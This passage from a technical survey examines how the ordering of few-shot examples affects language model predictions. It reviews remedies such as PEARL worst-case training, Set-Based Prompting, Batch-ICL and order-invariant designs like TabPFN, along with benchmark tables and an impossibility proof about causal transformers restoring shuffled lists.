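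The tweet data give weak evidence of a recency effect. For optimism, the rarest emotion, all three models did best when the examples were grouped by class with the rarest class last, next to the query. The improvement over a random order was again small, between 0.008 and 0.015. Including as many examples of optimism as of the other emotions helped more in two of the three models. Compared with ordinary random sampling, it raised F1 from 0.568 to 0.618 for the smaller Llama and from 0.439 to 0.497 for Mixtral.

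Choosing a good ordering raises accuracy but leaves the model just as sensitive to order. The user no longer sees labels flip because the order stays fixed. Another equally sensible ordering would still reverse the labels of borderline cases.

### Training on the hardest orderings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tried to reduce the sensitivity itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the model's loss on whatever orderings the training data contain. PEARL lowers it on the worst ordering of each prompt. In simplified form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that achieve

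$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)}\left[\max_\pi \; \ell(\theta;\, \pi(p), x, y)\right],$$

where $p$ is the set of examples, $x$ the query, $y$ the correct answer, $\pi$ an ordering and $\ell$ the loss. Suppose a prompt has two orderings with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and a change to the weights would make both 0.5. Training on the first ordering alone would count this as a step backwards. PEARL counts it as progress, because the worst loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

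Trying every ordering at every training step would take too long, so the researchers train a second, smaller network to generate orderings that raise the language model's loss. They alternate between training this network and training the language model to lower that loss. They discard the smaller network afterwards, so the finished model is as fast as any other of its size.

Llama-3-8B was trained on 1,950 cases from 13 tasks and tested on 400 cases from four other tasks, including multiple-choice questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct answer. "Worst" uses the lowest score for each case across all orderings.

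| Training | 2 examples: average / worst | 3 examples: average / worst | 4 examples: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 59.7 / 30.6 |
| Ordinary, examples shuffled | 57.5 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 57.7 / 31.8 |
| PEARL | 62.9 / 56.4 | 63.1 / 46.9 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

PEARL improved both scores. The much simpler remedy of shuffling the examples during ordinary training made little difference. The worst score falls from left to right in every row partly because the number of possible orderings rises from two to six to 24.

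PEARL still left a large gap between average and worst-case scores. With four examples, the gap was 23.5 points, down from 29.1 with ordinary training. On the grammar task, PEARL averaged 64.7 with a worst-case score of 52.0. Reordering the examples can change the score on each sentence by at most one full mark, so the order must still have affected the answers to at least about 13% of the sentences.

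The benefit extended to longer prompts. On prompts with 8 to 64 examples, worst-case scores after training with five examples were 24% to 40% higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary training. The tests cover models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the method requires the ability to change a model's weights.

### Reading the examples separately

Training can reduce the effect of order, but only changing the model's computation can guarantee that it disappears. A transformer's output depends on the order of the examples because of its positional encoding and its causal mask. To remove both causes, an implementation can start every example at the same position number and block attention between examples, while letting the query attend to all of them.

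McIlroy-Young, Olson and Brown (2024) present Set-Based Prompting in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. They prove that, with this method, changing the order of any parts of the prompt that the user selects, such as answer options, does not change the model's output. The method works with any transformer and needs no further training.

This method lowers accuracy because the model was not trained on inputs in this format. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned the model on prompts in the new format, which significantly improved its accuracy on questions. A training objective that rewards a clear margin between right and wrong answers worked much better than the standard one. Fine-tuning gives up one advantage of the original method, which could be added to a finished model without further training.

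*Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) separates the examples more completely. For four examples, the model processes four prompts, each with one example and the query. At one chosen layer, the method averages the four attention outputs at the last token and puts the result into a fifth run on the query alone. The remaining layers then produce the answer. Because the average is the same in any order, the order of the examples can't change the label.

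Using separate prompts is also faster. If every input and label has length $T$, an ordinary prompt with $N$ examples has length $(2N+1)T$, and attention requires computation proportional to the square of that length. The separate prompts require $N(3T)^2 + T^2$. For four examples, that is $37T^2$ instead of $81T^2$. In practice, the time to process the AG News test set fell by 26%, from 697 to 513 seconds.

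The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-13B. Parallel Context Windows is an older method that gives every example the same position numbers.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Batch-ICL | Parallel Context Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 63.8 | 69.7 | 51.9 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.1 | 56.7 | 51.2 |
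| AG News (topics) | 30.5 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 52.4 | 56.5 | 63.8 |

Parallel Context Windows lost 5 to 22 points on three of the five tasks. Batch-ICL gained on all five, but most of the scores with ordinary prompting are so low that the gains are weak evidence of how it would affect a prompt that works. Guessing would give 25% on AG News, where Lu and colleagues got 77.6% from a much smaller GPT-2 model with two examples. The most striking gain, from 40.5% to 66.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MRPC, is also suspicious. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC have the same meaning, so a model that always answered yes would score about as well.

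Batch-ICL also needs labelled cases to choose the layer. The model can't compare examples, because it processes each one in a separate run. The researchers found some advantage in letting examples interact and proposed a version that repeats the averaging over several layers to recover part of it. Chen, Shen and colleagues object that combining one-example runs works for classification but harms tasks in which the model writes a longer answer.

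Some evidence suggests that ignoring order can improve accuracy when the training suits it. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to learn linear functions from examples, then tested them on data unlike the training data. A simple network whose design ignores the order of the examples beat ordinary transformers, and transformers with identical position encodings did best. Ignoring order suits linear functions because each example is a separate measurement of the same few weights.

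### A table model designed to ignore order

TabPFN, the model for tabular data that Liu and colleagues tested, shows that a model designed to be order-invariant isn't always so. It has each cell attend to the other cells in its row and column, rather than reading the data as one long line of text. The researchers repeated their numeric prediction test 100 times with newly generated data, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the average change in prediction error.

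| Solved cases | Columns shuffled | Cases reversed | Numbers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.83% | 0.76% | 1.16% |
| 20 | 3.04% | 1.36% | 1.64% |
| 500 | 1.34% | 0.46% | 0.58% |
| 4,000 | 0.75% | 0.20% | 0.22% |

Rerunning the same prompt gave identical predictions, so the differences between orderings are not run-to-run noise. Liu and colleagues compare the model to a calculator whose sums depend on the order of the numbers, and think even a small change in predictions due to order makes a tool unsuitable for fitting data.

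The last column supports a milder reading. For "Rounded", the researchers cut the inputs from 15 decimal places to 10, a change far too small to matter to the task, yet the error moved slightly more than when they reversed the cases. TabPFN therefore seems to amplify tiny numerical differences, and reordering can produce such differences even in a design that is mathematically invariant. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Shuffling the columns had at least about twice the effect of rounding, so column order probably matters in some other way too. The test did not involve classification, so it gives no flip rate.

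### Why a causal model cannot undo a shuffle

A model could ignore the order of its examples by sorting them internally before using them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* proves that a simplified transformer can't do a related task, in which it receives a shuffled list and an exact description of the shuffle and has to reproduce the original list somewhere in its internal vectors. This task should be easier than sorting real examples, which would require the model to work out the right order first.

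The proof depends on the causal mask, which stops information from moving to earlier positions. If the list A, B, C is shuffled to B, C, A, the description of the shuffle fills positions 1 to 3 and the shuffled items fill positions 4 to 6. The restored list needs three positions in a row, so its first item, A, must appear at position 4 or earlier. But A doesn't enter the network until position 6. Every shuffle that changes the order has at least one item that must move to an earlier position to restore the list. Adding layers doesn't help, because the mask applies in all of them.

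The theorem covers attention-only networks with a simple code for each position. Real models also have feed-forward layers, but these process each position separately and can't carry information from later positions to earlier ones, so the same obstacle should exist in real models.

Without the mask, two layers are enough to restore the list. The researchers trained small networks on lists of ten items, and the error fell almost to zero without the mask but stayed at the level of random guessing with it.

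The result does not rule out a causal model that ignores the order of its examples. Sorting the examples would make a model order-invariant, but it isn't necessary, because the last token in a few-shot prompt can attend to every example and could average them. The theorem rules out only sorting, and only when the network has to restore the list within the space of the prompt.

With blank tokens after the list, two layers again suffice, even with the mask, because the network can rebuild the list at those positions. A model that reasons before it answers also gains positions after the prompt. The researchers suggest that this extra space may be part of why reasoning helps, even when the intermediate text has no useful content, but they did not test this on a language model.
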